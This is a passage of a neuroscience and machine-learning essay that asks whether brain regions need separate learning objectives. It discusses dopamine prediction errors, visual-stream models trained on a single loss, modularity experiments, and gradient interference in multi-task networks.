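The first premise, as worded, requires only that brain regions learn from different signals, and the recordings from the tail and the ventral striatum support that well. But the 2016 hypothesis was about objectives, which researchers can't record and have to infer. An objective determines what the teaching signal would be in every situation, but a recording shows the signal only at one place while an animal does one task, so several objectives may fit the same recordings.

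Lee, Sagiv and colleagues (2024), in *A feature-specific prediction-error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, propose that dopamine neurons send different signals even though they serve one objective. In their model, the brain estimates future reward by adding up contributions from many features of the situation, such as where the animal is and what it sees. Each neuron computes the error for its own feature. In simplified form, with $n$ features,

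$$\delta_i = \frac{r}{n} + V_i' - V_i$$

where $V_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ a moment ago and $V_i'$ is its contribution now. Suppose that there are two features and no reward has arrived. If the animal's new position raises the estimate by 0.3 and what it sees lowers it by 0.1, one neuron signals 0.3 and the other −0.1. A researcher who recorded both might conclude that they teach different things. But they add up to 0.2, the ordinary reward prediction error for the whole situation.

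This model explains a good deal of variety among dopamine cells while keeping the single objective of predicting reward. Costa and colleagues argue that such models can't easily explain the results of their experiment, because the sounds in its first phase had no connection to reward and so should have produced no reward prediction error.

An experiment by Liebana and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell one prediction error from several. They trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and 30 learned to do it. Some of these used a shortcut, such as learning what to do when the pattern was on the right and making the opposite choice whenever it wasn't there. In mice that used this shortcut, dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum came to respond to the pattern on the right but not to the one on the left, even when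 the mice were equally accurate on both sides. The absence of a pattern on the right also reliably guided these mice to the reward. A prediction error based on all the information they used would have reflected this, but the dopamine signal didn't.

The researchers then built two versions of a neural network. One learned from a single error, the difference between the reward and the network's total prediction. In the other, each of three groups of connections learned by reducing the square of its own error. The error for the first layer was calculated from the total prediction. In the second layer, the error for one pathway was calculated from only the prediction based on the visual patterns, and the error for the other from only the prediction based on features that never changed between trials. Both versions reproduced the way the mice learned.

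In five mice that used the shortcut, Liebana and colleagues triggered dopamine release after wrong choices. This changed later choices only for the pattern that the mouse had learned to use. In a similar experiment, they instead gave water after wrong choices, and choices shifted across all trials, including those with no pattern on the screen. Only the network with three errors reproduced this difference.

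The three-error network has separate objectives, but all three losses measure the error in predicting the same reward, and they differ only in what the prediction is based on. Marblestone and colleagues envisioned objectives that differ much more than this.

### Theories with a single objective

Several theories explain the differences between brain regions without giving them different objectives. The oldest is based on the cortex's uniform structure. Nearly all of the cortex has the same layers and main types of cell, and in 1978 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle argued that it performs the same basic operation everywhere. Mriganka Sur and colleagues later found evidence for this by rerouting signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes hearing. Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the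 visual cortex do.

This makes it unlikely that the auditory cortex has an objective that works only for sound. It doesn't rule out smaller differences, such as a built-in preference for faces or voices. The argument applies only to the cortex, because the cerebellum and the striatum have very different circuits.

Predictive coding is one proposal for the shared operation. In this proposal, each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, and the lower area sends back the part that the prediction missed. Connections change to make these errors smaller. Each area has a different error signal because it predicts different activity, but all the areas can be reducing the same total error.

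Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends the idea to the whole brain and to action. Its central quantity is

$$F = -\log p(o) + D$$

Here $o$ is the sensory input and $p(o)$ is the probability that the brain's internal model gave it. The first term is therefore the same kind of surprise that a language model's training reduces. $D$ measures how far the brain's current beliefs about the causes of $o$ are from the best beliefs that its model allows, and it is never negative. An animal can reduce $F$ by improving its beliefs or its model, or by acting to make its sensory input less surprising. On this theory, an animal looks for food because its model gives a high probability to being well fed, so the theory treats reward as a kind of expectation.

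The results of Costa and colleagues fit this theory, since a brain that reduces every kind of prediction error should have errors about neutral sounds as well as about food. The theory's main weakness is its flexibility. Almost any behaviour reduces $F$ under some internal model, so the theory is hard to test unless researchers state the model in advance. And if evolution has to build in separate expectations of being fed and of staying warm, these expectations function much like separate rewards, and the disagreement about how many objectives the brain has would be partly about terminology.

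Researchers could still test the two views by giving two regions the same input. The regions should learn the same things if they differ only in their input, and different things if they differ in their objectives. The rerouting experiments in ferrets come close to this test, and they support the first view for the auditory and visual cortex. Greenstreet and colleagues did something closer to the reverse when they delivered similar artificial pulses of dopamine to two regions with different inputs. The mice learned different things depending on the region. So wiring can affect what a region learns even when the teaching signal is similar, and the evidence that the natural signals differ has to come from the recordings. Researchers could also try to swap the teaching signals of two regions, which may be easier in fruit flies, whose dopamine cells serve separate compartments of a small memory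 centre.

A more precise test follows from the condition for a single objective in the previous section, which requires influences between the parts to match in both directions. Greenstreet and colleagues mention theories in which the habits stored in the tail act as a default way of behaving. Suppose that the whole system had one objective of this kind:

$$J = \text{reward} - \beta \times \text{departure from habit}$$

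The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from a habit. The tail could increase $J$ by moving its predictions towards the actions the mouse takes, which is what an action prediction error does. The tail's signal is therefore compatible with a single objective, even though the signal doesn't include reward.

If both systems were increasing $J$, the reward system would have to penalize departures from habit, so dopamine in the ventral striatum should be lower after an unusual action than after a habitual one, even if the mouse expected and received the same reward for both. In the two-part model of Greenstreet and colleagues, the reward system learns only from errors about reward, so the strength of the habit should not affect this dopamine signal. To test this, an experimenter would need to train mice to prefer one of two actions, make the two equally rewarding, and record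 dopamine in the ventral striatum as the mice chose between them.

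## Whether one objective can produce specialised regions

A single loss can give different parts of a system different jobs, so the specialised parts of the visual cortex need not have different objectives. In the taxi program, both parameters were trained on the same squared error, but one came to represent the price per kilometre and the other the starting charge. The visual cortex divides its work in a far more elaborate way. Researchers have tested whether a single loss could produce that division too, by training artificial networks and comparing them with recordings from the brain.

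### The three visual streams

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. From there, information spreads along several routes called streams. The ventral stream runs along the underside of the brain, through areas such as V2 and V4, and supports the recognition of objects. The dorsal stream runs up towards the crown and helps guide actions such as reaching. The lateral stream runs along the side of the brain and processes motion and social information.

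These differences appear even in an analysis that wasn't designed to find them. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, used brain scans of four people looking at photographs to break down each stream's responses into 20 components. The most consistent ventral components responded to faces, places, bodies, text and food. Lateral ones responded to groups of people interacting, implied motion and hand actions. The dorsal components were harder to interpret.

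Researchers disagree about the number of streams. According to the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, some divide the dorsal stream into at least three pathways and the ventral stream into as many as six.

The usual explanation for the streams is that each exists to serve its own kind of behaviour. This fits well with separate objectives but doesn't require them, because a stream can be useful for reaching even if its synapses never changed in response to how well a reach went.

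### How researchers compare networks with brains

To work out what a brain area does, researchers train networks on candidate objectives and check which network best predicts recordings from that area. Ideally, the networks share an architecture and training images, and are tested on the same pictures the people or animals saw. If a network trained to estimate depth predicts the recordings better than one trained to name objects, researchers may infer that the area's function is closer to estimating depth.

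Two measures of fit are common. The first, linear encoding, predicts the response $y$ at one point in the brain from a weighted sum of the responses $x_i$ of the network's units:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

The researchers choose the weights using most of the pictures and test the prediction on the rest. The second measure, representational similarity analysis, compares pairs of pictures. If two pictures produce similar responses in the brain area, they should also produce similar responses in the network.

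Both measures can miss differences in what individual cells respond to. Suppose a brain area has two cells, whose responses are (1, 0) to a face and (0, 1) to a house. A network has two units, whose responses, measured from a baseline, are (0.71, 0.71) to the face and (−0.71, 0.71) to the house. The area has a face cell and a house cell, but the network has neither, and its second unit responds equally to both pictures. Yet the distance between the two response patterns is 1.41 in both systems, and weighted sums of the network's units reproduce both cells' responses almost exactly, so either measure would show a near-perfect match.

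The networks that Marvi and colleagues tested matched all three visual streams well on two standard measures. The researchers then used a new measure, based on how often two pictures produce their strongest response in the same component, and found that the networks matched the ventral stream much better than the other two. So a claim that one network explains the whole visual system may rest partly on a measure that misses these differences.

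Networks with different objectives can also fit the same brain area. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* (2021) found that nine object-recognition networks, which differed mainly in architecture, all predicted brain scans of the upper ventral stream well after training and fitting. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) extends this finding to objectives, since networks trained to estimate spatial properties also came to resemble the ventral stream, which is associated with recognition.

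A good fit between a network and a brain area shows that they have learned similar features, but not that they learned them from the same objective. A poor fit doesn't rule out a shared objective, because the mismatch may come from the network's architecture or training images.

### One loss with a spatial constraint

Cells in the cortex lie on a sheet, and neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things. Ordinary artificial networks have no such arrangement within a layer, beyond a rough correspondence with positions in the image. Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex* (2024), added one. They gave every unit in a standard image network a position on a simulated sheet of cortex, with the size of each layer's sheet based on the size of the matching area in humans. Then they trained the network on this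 loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \alpha_k \, SL_k$$

The first term is a self-supervised loss called SimCLR. It rewards the network for representing two altered versions of one photograph, such as different crops, similarly to each other and differently from other photographs. $SL_k$ is the spatial loss of layer $k$, and its weight $\alpha_k$ was 0.25 in every layer.

The spatial loss is lower when nearby units have more strongly correlated responses than distant ones. If unit A is close to unit B and far from unit C, but A's responses have a correlation of 0.1 with B's and 0.6 with C's, the loss is high. Training keeps the units in place but changes what they respond to, adjusting the connections so that A's correlation with B rises relative to its correlation with C.

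In V1, cells that prefer edges at similar angles lie near one another and form a smooth map. The map contains pinwheels, points around which all the preferred angles meet. Margalit and colleagues compared the early layers of their network with V1 in macaque monkeys, and tested how well a simple classifier could name objects from the network's features:

| | With spatial loss | Without spatial loss | Macaque V1 |
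|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of the map of angles | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.68 |
| Pinwheel density | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 | about 3.1 |
| Share of units sharply tuned to an angle | 20–31% | 35–50% | 45% |
| Accuracy at naming objects | 43.9% | 48.5% | – |

The spatial loss made the maps much more realistic, but it made the tuning of individual units less realistic and somewhat reduced accuracy. Although the loss had no term for faces, a later layer developed patches that responded to particular categories, such as faces and places. These matched human patches in number and size.

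In the 2023 preprint *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues applied the same approach to all three streams, comparing networks with a very large set of human brain scans. Networks trained for the behaviours associated with particular streams poorly predicted both the responses and the layout of the cortex. A self-supervised network with the spatial constraint predicted the responses, and its units separated into regions resembling the three streams. Finzi and colleagues conclude that streams arise from a balance between learning generally useful features and keeping similar cells together.

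An earlier conference abstract, *Topographic DCNNs trained on a single self-supervised task capture the functional organization* (2022), reports that the match was best with a self-supervised loss and a suitable weight on the spatial term. It treats the spatial term as a proxy for short wiring, since cells that respond alike often need to connect. If neighbouring units must be similar, very different units must end up far apart, so a rule about neighbours can organise a whole sheet.

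The word "single" in the preprint's title could mislead, because Margalit and colleagues describe their network as balancing two objectives. But a weighted sum of losses is still one objective, so the result is evidence against inferring separate objectives from specialised regions.

The result is weaker evidence that the real streams share an objective. It came from comparing narrow tasks with one broad self-supervised loss, and a broad loss may simply teach more of what any visual area needs. Two broad losses, one for each of two streams, might fit better still. The data are also limited. Margalit and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, and *3D View Prediction Models of the Dorsal Visual Stream* (2023) describes how its eight participants each viewed 9,000–10,000 photographs. They kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and reported which pictures they had seen before. Still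 pictures and a memory task are poorly suited to showing what is distinctive about regions that process motion or guide the hand.

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, produced patches specialised for faces and scenes without giving either its own objective. They took AlexNet, a network already trained to recognise objects, and left it unchanged. They then spread the 4,096 features of one of its late layers over a 20 × 20 grid so that neighbouring points had similar preferences. The face and scene patches appeared within larger zones for animals and for objects of different sizes. An untrained network didn't produce those larger zones. The grid lacked some known features of the human ventral stream.

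### One predictive loss and two pathways

Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, used video clips and recordings from individual cells in mice. They trained networks on the clips with a loss called contrastive predictive coding. The network encodes each short stretch of video, predicts the code of a later stretch from the earlier ones, and has to pick the true later code from a set of alternatives.

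Bakhtiari and colleagues first trained a network with a single pathway. It resembled the ventral areas of the mouse cortex, but it matched the most dorsal area no better than an untrained network did. They suspected that shape and motion features were competing for the same units. A network should ignore motion when recognising shapes and ignore shape when recognising motion, and if shape features reduce the loss more, they will take over the shared units.

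The second network split into two identical pathways after its first layer and joined them again at the end. Each pathway had half as many channels, and the whole network had 285,000 parameters instead of 435,000. The design did not assign a function to either pathway. After training on the same loss, one pathway resembled the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. The match to the most dorsal area was much better than before, though the match to two ventral areas fell slightly.

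The ventral-like pathway was better at classifying objects, while the dorsal-like pathway was better at judging which of four directions a cloud of dots was moving in. When only 20% of the dots moved together, the dorsal-like pathway got just under 40% right, compared with 25% by chance. Its accuracy improved when it was given more frames, whereas the ventral-like pathway's accuracy fell.

When Bakhtiari and colleagues trained the same two-pathway network to label human actions in the videos, both pathways became ventral-like. In their experiments, specialisation required both the split and the predictive loss. However, they tried only two supervised tasks, and they acknowledge that a combination of more natural ones might also work. The division between ventral and dorsal areas is also less clear in mice than in primates.

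The July 2025 preprint *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* compared families of networks with hours of human brain recordings and behaviour. It identifies two basic computations, recognising objects and recognising motion regardless of what is moving, and reports that both emerge from prediction, when a network learns to model how the world changes. But it describes their organisation in the cortex as continuous rather than divided into streams. It therefore disagrees with Finzi and colleagues about what a model has to explain, although both preprints attribute the result to one objective.

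### Areas that match particular tasks

Dwivedi, Bonner and colleagues (2021) found that different brain areas match networks trained on different tasks. In *Unveiling functions of the visual cortex using task-specific deep neural networks*, they compared 18 networks with brain scans of 16 people viewing indoor scenes. The parts of the networks they compared had the same architecture, training images and learning algorithm, and differed only in the training task. Networks trained on two-dimensional image properties, such as edges, best matched early visual areas. Those trained on three-dimensional structure best matched dorsal areas, and those trained on meaning, such as the type of scene, best matched ventral areas.

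Separate objectives would produce this pattern, but two details weaken the case for them. Many areas matched several kinds of task about equally well, which Dwivedi and colleagues take to mean that these areas have several functions. A shared objective that taught features useful for all those tasks would produce the same result. The fits were also modest. Across 15 areas, the best three networks together explained 1.4% to 27% of the variance, with a median of 4.4%. Much of the rest is noise, though, and in nine areas they explained more than 60% of what the researchers estimated any model could explain.

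Recordings from single cells give a sharper comparison. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (Cadena, Willeke et al., 2024) tested how well 23 networks predicted the responses of reliable cells in two monkeys, 202 in V4 and 342 in V1. In V4, the two best networks had learned to classify scenes and objects, and their predictions correlated with the cells' average responses at 0.412 and 0.409. Networks that had learned about three-dimensional structure were close behind, and the best of them achieved 81% of the scene network's improvement over an untrained network.

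The choice of task mattered less in V1. Networks trained to label the parts of a picture, estimate depth, or divide a flat image into regions all scored about 0.69. V4 is therefore more specialised than V1, and its features suit classification better than the alternatives tested. But even the best network explained only about 12.5% of the variance in V4 that wasn't noise, so an objective that wasn't tested might explain V4 much better.

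*STSBench* (2026), which introduces a dataset of recordings from the dorsal stream, describes earlier work by Patrick Mineault, a co-author of the two-pathway study, and others. They compared a network trained to estimate its own movement through a scene with one trained to recognise actions, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. An animal could learn to estimate self-motion by prediction, since its own movement determines much of what it will see next, so the finding is compatible with a predictive loss shared by both streams.

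Choi and colleagues (2023) favour the usual explanation, that different objectives produce specialised regions. Their model, described in *A Dual-Stream Neural Network Explains the Functional Segregation of Dorsal and Ventral*, has one stream for directing attention and another for recognising objects. They speculate that these different goals shape the streams' responses more than differences in the input from the eyes do.

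Local objectives also have some support. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) gives every layer of a network its own self-supervised loss. This network predicted the responses of cells in primate V1, V2 and V4 better than a network of the same architecture trained to recognise objects. All the layers have the same kind of loss, applied over longer stretches of time in layers that cover more of the image. This would suit a cortex whose regions learn locally by a shared method. However, the object-recognition network both learned from labels and had a single loss at the end, so the comparison doesn't show that local losses work better than one self-supervised loss for the whole network.

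### Several tasks inside one network

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, asked why the brain processes faces separately from other objects. They trained one network to recognise faces and another, with the same architecture, to recognise objects. Each network did worse than the one trained for the task when tested on the other's task, so the features that suit faces and objects are different. They then trained a single network on both tasks, and it developed separate systems for faces and objects without any built-in division.

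*A tale of two lexica*, which models how the brain represents words, takes the first result as support for the view that the brain optimises features for specific tasks. That is reasonable, but a brain can optimise features this way without giving each region its own objective. In the combined network, the separation came from training on one combined loss.

*From Tasks to Topology* (2025) reports a similar result for the streams. A single network trained to classify three-dimensional objects and predict how to grasp them developed distinct pathways for perception and action. Both experiments support the usual view that the brain's tasks help explain its divisions, but they count against the further claim that each division needs its own objective. Finzi and colleagues produced specialised parts without using separate tasks. One loss can therefore produce specialised parts in at least two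 ways, and it is hard to tell from the mature cortex which of them, if either, the brain uses.

### When separate structure leads to specialised function

Specialisation doesn't follow automatically from dividing a network into modules. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a small network whose division they could control exactly. It had two modules of 25 neurons, and each received a different handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and exchange just one bit of information with the other.

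Béna and Goodman varied the proportion $p$ of possible connections between the modules that existed. A standard measure of structural separation is then

$$Q = \frac{1 - p}{2(1 + p)}$$

$Q$ is 0 when all the connections exist and approaches 0.5 as they disappear. At a $Q$ of 0.4, which counts as very modular, $p$ is about 0.11, or roughly 69 of the 625 possible connections. Even when $Q$ was above 0.4, the modules were only weakly specialised, with each also carrying information about the other's digit. Strong specialisation appeared only when almost all the connections were gone.

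Three other conditions made modules specialise more. The first was that features of the environment varied independently. When the two digits were usually the same, one was nearly enough to predict the other, and the modules didn't divide the work. The second was that modules had few neurons or few connections. The third was that each module received separate input. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. A module's degree of specialisation also changed while it processed a single input.

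These conditions help to explain the result in mice. The two pathways in Bakhtiari and colleagues' network shared their input, which should discourage specialisation. But each had only half the usual number of channels, and shape and motion can vary independently in a video, both of which should encourage it. The action-labelling network had the same structure but its pathways didn't specialise, perhaps because its task rewarded one kind of feature much more than the other. Béna and Goodman's network is tiny, and they present their conditions as findings about that network rather than laws of the brain. Still, all its modules learned from one task, and whether they specialised depended on the wiring, the neurons available and the data.

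### The consequences for the second premise

The second premise of the argument for AI is that differences between the regions' learning signals contribute to what the brain can do. Visual specialisation is weak support for this premise because one loss can produce separate regions for shape and motion. The brain may benefit greatly from having such regions, but the benefit need not come from separate objectives. To support the premise, researchers would have to vary the objectives while keeping the structure fixed. For example, they could train the two-pathway network once with a shared predictive loss and once with a different self-supervised loss for each pathway, then compare the networks' abilities and their match to the brain.

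An engineer could also copy the brain's division of labour without giving the parts different objectives. In a 2022 talk at BIRS, a mathematics research centre in Canada, Blake Richards, who co-wrote the mouse study, suggested that parallel pathways with self-supervised learning might be a good strategy for control in AI systems. It is less clear that an engineer should copy the spatial constraint. If its purpose is to save wiring inside a skull, a computer may gain little from it, and Margalit and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy.

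These results don't address the differences between the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. The case for those differences is based on physically distinct teaching signals. The models that reproduced the visual streams from one loss learned from images without reward, so they aren't evidence that one predictive loss would also produce a system that learns which actions lead to reward. They also don't account for the whole visual cortex, since Zhong and colleagues found reward-predicting activity in its anterior areas.

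The lesion experiments by Greenstreet and colleagues are more directly relevant to the second premise. They show that the dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum contributes to learning, but they don't show whether the tail would have been just as useful if it received the same reward signal as the rest of the striatum.

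## When separate pathways learn better than a shared one

When two tasks share parameters in a neural network, learning one can undo what the network has learned about the other. This problem, called interference, is a reason to separate pathways that doesn't depend on evidence from the brain. Whether it is a sufficient reason depends on how else the network could avoid interference.

### The smallest case

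Suppose a system has a single parameter, $w$, and two tasks. The loss is $(w - 1)^2$ for task A and $(w + 1)^2$ for task B. Their sum is $2w^2 + 2$, so training on both brings $w$ to 0, where each task has a loss of 1. The derivatives there are −2 for A and 2 for B, which cancel, so learning stops. If each task had its own parameter, A's would settle at 1 and B's at −1, and both losses would be 0.

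Changing the weights in the sum doesn't solve the problem. If A has weight 0.7 and B has weight 0.3, $w$ settles at 0.4. The loss for A falls to 0.36, but the loss for B rises to 1.96.

An input that identifies the task solves the problem without separate pathways. Let $t$ be 1 during task A and −1 during task B, and let the system's output be $w + vt$, where $v$ is a second parameter. The target is still 1 for A and −1 for B. With $w = 0$ and $v = 1$, the system gets both right, even though both tasks use and adjust both parameters. The gradient for A is always a multiple of (1, 1) and the gradient for B a multiple of (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so a gradient step on one task leaves the other's loss unchanged.

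Interference can also come from having too few units. For example, a network might have to report a picture's brightness for task A and its contrast for task B, using a single hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) for both. If brightness and contrast vary independently, one number can't represent both, and each task's loss pushes the unit's incoming connections in a different direction. Adding a second hidden unit lets the network represent both quantities, even if each output still uses both units.

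In larger networks, researchers usually look for interference in the gradients. A small training step of size $\eta$ down task A's gradient $g_A$ changes task B's loss by about $-\eta \, g_A \cdot g_B$. When $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative, the two gradients conflict, and the step increases task B's loss.

### The "what" and "where" experiments

In *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) used small networks to explore why the brain identifies objects in one pathway and locates them in another. Each of the 81 images showed one of nine patterns in one of nine positions on a 5 × 5 grid. The network had to report the pattern (the "what" task) and its position (the "where" task). In some networks, every hidden unit connected to all the outputs. In others, some hidden units connected only to the "what" outputs and the rest only to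 the "where" outputs.

The split networks developed more efficient internal representations than the shared networks only when both halves had enough units. Because the two halves share no parameters, the experiment tests separate structure rather than separate objectives.

In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto tried a system that had to work out the division for itself. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, describe a later version and its results on the same two tasks. Three expert networks receive the image and the name of the current task. A gating network receives only the name of the task and gives each expert $i$ a weight $g_i$, which determines how much that expert contributes to the answer. During learning, each expert's correction is multiplied by

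$$h_i = \frac{g_i \, e^{-E_i/2}}{\sum_j g_j \, e^{-E_j/2}}$$

where $E_i$ is the expert's squared error (with the scaling parameter set to 1). Suppose that two experts have equal weights and squared errors of 1 and 4. Their corrections are then multiplied by 0.82 and 0.18, so the expert that was already closer to the answer learns more from the example. The gate also moves towards these values, so it will rely more on that expert for the same task next time.

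The three experts had 36, 18 and no hidden units. The "where" task is simple enough to learn without hidden units. In every simulation, the expert without them learned "where" and one of the larger experts learned "what". Jacobs and Jordan also trained a system of six experts to move a simulated robot arm carrying different loads. The system learned much faster than a single network, and different experts came to handle light, medium and heavy loads.

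The experts and the gate all learn by increasing the likelihood of the correct answers, so this is another case of specialised parts sharing a single objective.

### How the learning rule affects the result

*Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) tested whether evolution would favour the split in simulated populations of networks. The networks inherited their learning rates and the number of hidden units that were shared or dedicated to one task, and those that performed the two tasks better were more likely to reproduce. When the networks learned by reducing squared error, as in the 1989 study, the population evolved a complete split. When they learned from cross-entropy, it evolved a fully shared structure, and these networks did better than the split ones. Doubling the number of hidden units to 36 made the squared-error result unreliable, and even a different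 random seed could change which structure evolved.

A later paper explains why the loss matters so much. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, considers an output $o$ between 0 and 1 with a target $t$. If $h$ is the activity of a hidden unit, its connection to the output changes by

$$\Delta w_{\text{squared}} = \eta \, h \, (t - o) \, o \, (1 - o) \qquad \Delta w_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \eta \, h \, (t - o)$$

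Suppose the target is 1, but learning the other task has driven the output down to 0.01. The extra factor $o(1 - o)$ in the squared-error gradient is then about 0.01, so the correction is about a hundred times smaller than with cross-entropy. With squared error, the network therefore recovers slowly from interference, and splitting it prevents much of the damage. With cross-entropy, the network recovers quickly and gains more from letting every hidden unit contribute to both tasks.

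Bullinaria tested this explanation with two other versions of squared error:

| Learning rule | Structure that evolved | Speed of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, targets of 0 and 1 | Split | Slowest |
| Squared error, targets of 0.1 and 0.9 | Split | Third |
| Squared error, with 0.1 added to the factor $o(1 - o)$ | Shared | Second |
| Cross-entropy | Shared | Fastest |

Adding 0.1 keeps the correction from vanishing, and this was enough to reverse the result. When Bullinaria let the learning rule evolve too, the population evolved almost pure cross-entropy and a shared structure. The learning rule also affected learning speed more than the structure did.

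The split returned when he limited networks to fewer than half of the possible connections between layers, and it evolved for all the pairs of tasks he studied. Real brains have far fewer connections than that, so he thinks scarce wiring can explain why they are modular. Like the spatial constraint of Margalit and colleagues, scarce wiring is a better reason for a brain to have separate pathways than for engineers to copy them.

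Whether separate pathways worked better also depended on the tasks. Bullinaria trained networks to classify points in two different ways, much as an animal might judge from two measurements whether another creature is edible and whether it is dangerous. With full connectivity, a shared network worked better for one pair of classifications and a split network worked better for another. He concludes that the value of modules in artificial systems depends on the application and that general rules for predicting it are hard to find.

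Language models are already trained with cross-entropy, so they don't have the weakness at the output that made separate pathways worthwhile in the original experiment. Tasks that need different features could still conflict in these models.

### Recent tests with larger networks

Han and Sereno (2024), in *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, review their own experiments with modern image networks. The networks had to identify and locate each of several items of clothing in a picture. They trained one pathway only on identity and another only on location, then froze both and trained shared layers to combine their outputs. These two-pathway networks took less time to train than single-pathway networks and were more accurate on new pictures. The advantage grew with the number of items in a picture.

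The two-pathway networks had as many units as the single-pathway networks but fewer connections. Two pathways with 100 units each per layer have 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000 connections between consecutive fully connected layers, whereas a single pathway with 200 units per layer has 40,000. Han and Sereno suggest that this may be why the two-pathway networks did better, since a network with fewer parameters is easier to train on limited data.

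Unlike the split networks of 1989, this design has separate objectives that affect learning. The shared layers depend on both pathways but can't change them, because the pathways are frozen. The experiment doesn't show whether freezing them helped. To find out, Han and Sereno would have to compare this design with a two-pathway network that learned both tasks together from the start.

In their preliminary results, two pathways were also more accurate on pairs of tasks drawn from identity, brightness, orientation and location. They speculate that separate pathways matter more when a network has to judge different attributes than when it has to identify different kinds of things, such as the faces and objects in the experiment by Dobs and colleagues.

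In *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, Mirebrahimi, Plaut and Behrmann (2026) avoided the problem of unequal size by matching the capacity of their single-path and dual-path networks. They made about 150,000 images from about 450 three-dimensional objects, shown from 250 viewpoints and at different positions, sizes and rotations. Each image was labelled with the object's category and the points where a hand could grip it. Both networks learned categorisation and grasping at the same time. The dual-path network used the same early layers for both tasks and separate later layers for each.

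Late separation sped up learning to grasp without making categorisation worse. In three tests of increasing difficulty, the dual-path network took significantly fewer passes through the training data to reach set levels of grasping performance. It also learned to categorise as fast as a network trained only to categorise, with the same final accuracy. Mirebrahimi and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced gradient interference in the late layers, while the early layers kept features that helped both tasks.

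The same experiment shows that sharing can help. On new viewpoints and new objects from familiar categories, both networks improved more at grasping than a network trained only to grasp. On objects from entirely new categories, only the dual-path network kept this advantage. The best arrangement was therefore partly shared, and the dual-path network still learned from one combined set of tasks.

These results come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes, so the practical value of the separation is still unclear. A network may also be able to develop a similar division by itself, as the undivided network in *From Tasks to Topology* did. Building in the separation might mainly save the time needed to develop it.

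*A tale of two lexica* provides similar evidence from language. It compared networks that learned to map spoken words to articulation, to meaning, or to both. The two tasks need different features. "Cat" sounds like both "cast" and "cats", but is closely related in meaning only to "cats". The network that learned both tasks was worse at finding the features needed for efficient mapping than the specialised networks were. This fits the interference explanation, though in the smallest case extra shared units would also have removed the conflict.

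### Resolving conflicts inside a shared network

Engineers who want to keep one network can try to change the gradients instead. In gradient surgery, the best-known method, training removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes the other task:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B \rVert^2} \, g_B \qquad \text{if } g_A \cdot g_B < 0$$

It does the same for $g_B$ and adds the results. Take $g_A = (1, 1)$ and $g_B = (-1, 0)$, whose dot product is −1. Surgery turns them into (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), which add up to (−0.5, 1.5). A small step based on this sum lowers both losses, while a step based on the original sum, (0, 1), lowers only the loss for A.

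Gradient surgery can't help if the network has no other direction to move in. In the one-parameter system, the gradients point in opposite directions whenever $w$ is between −1 and 1, so the method removes both completely and $w$ stays where it is.

In 2022, researchers began to doubt that such methods were worth the trouble. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with simply adding up the losses. The plain sum did as well or better on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems, as long as training also used the standard single-task techniques for improving stability and reducing overfitting. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the elaborate methods may have worked partly because they had the same effect as those techniques. Most of them also need a separate gradient for every task, which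 takes more memory and time.

Many engineers still use a plain sum for this reason. *AHA* (2025), which introduces a system for finding highlights in video, defends its fixed weights by arguing that tuned sums have matched or beaten specialised methods. It adds that, with well-behaved losses, training will reach a point where no task can improve without making another worse. That guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because $w = 0$ in the smallest case is such a point. *AutoScale* (2025) keeps the weighted sum but chooses the weights using measurements of training. It lists conflict as only one of five problems, along with one task's gradient dominating, tasks learning at different speeds, losses of very different sizes, and instability.

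### Conflict in large models

Kurin and colleagues' results don't settle whether interference matters in today's large models, which have far more parameters and train on many more kinds of data. Recent evidence is mixed. *PiKE* (2025), which proposes a method for adjusting the mix of training data, reports that conflicts are common in vision networks and small language models but rare in large-scale language model training, where the gradients of different tasks mostly pointed in similar directions or were nearly at right angles to each other.

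*PiKE* defines conflict fairly leniently, counting it only when a task's gradient opposes the overall gradient. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 0) oppose each other, but neither opposes their sum, (0, 1), so this definition would not count them as a conflict.

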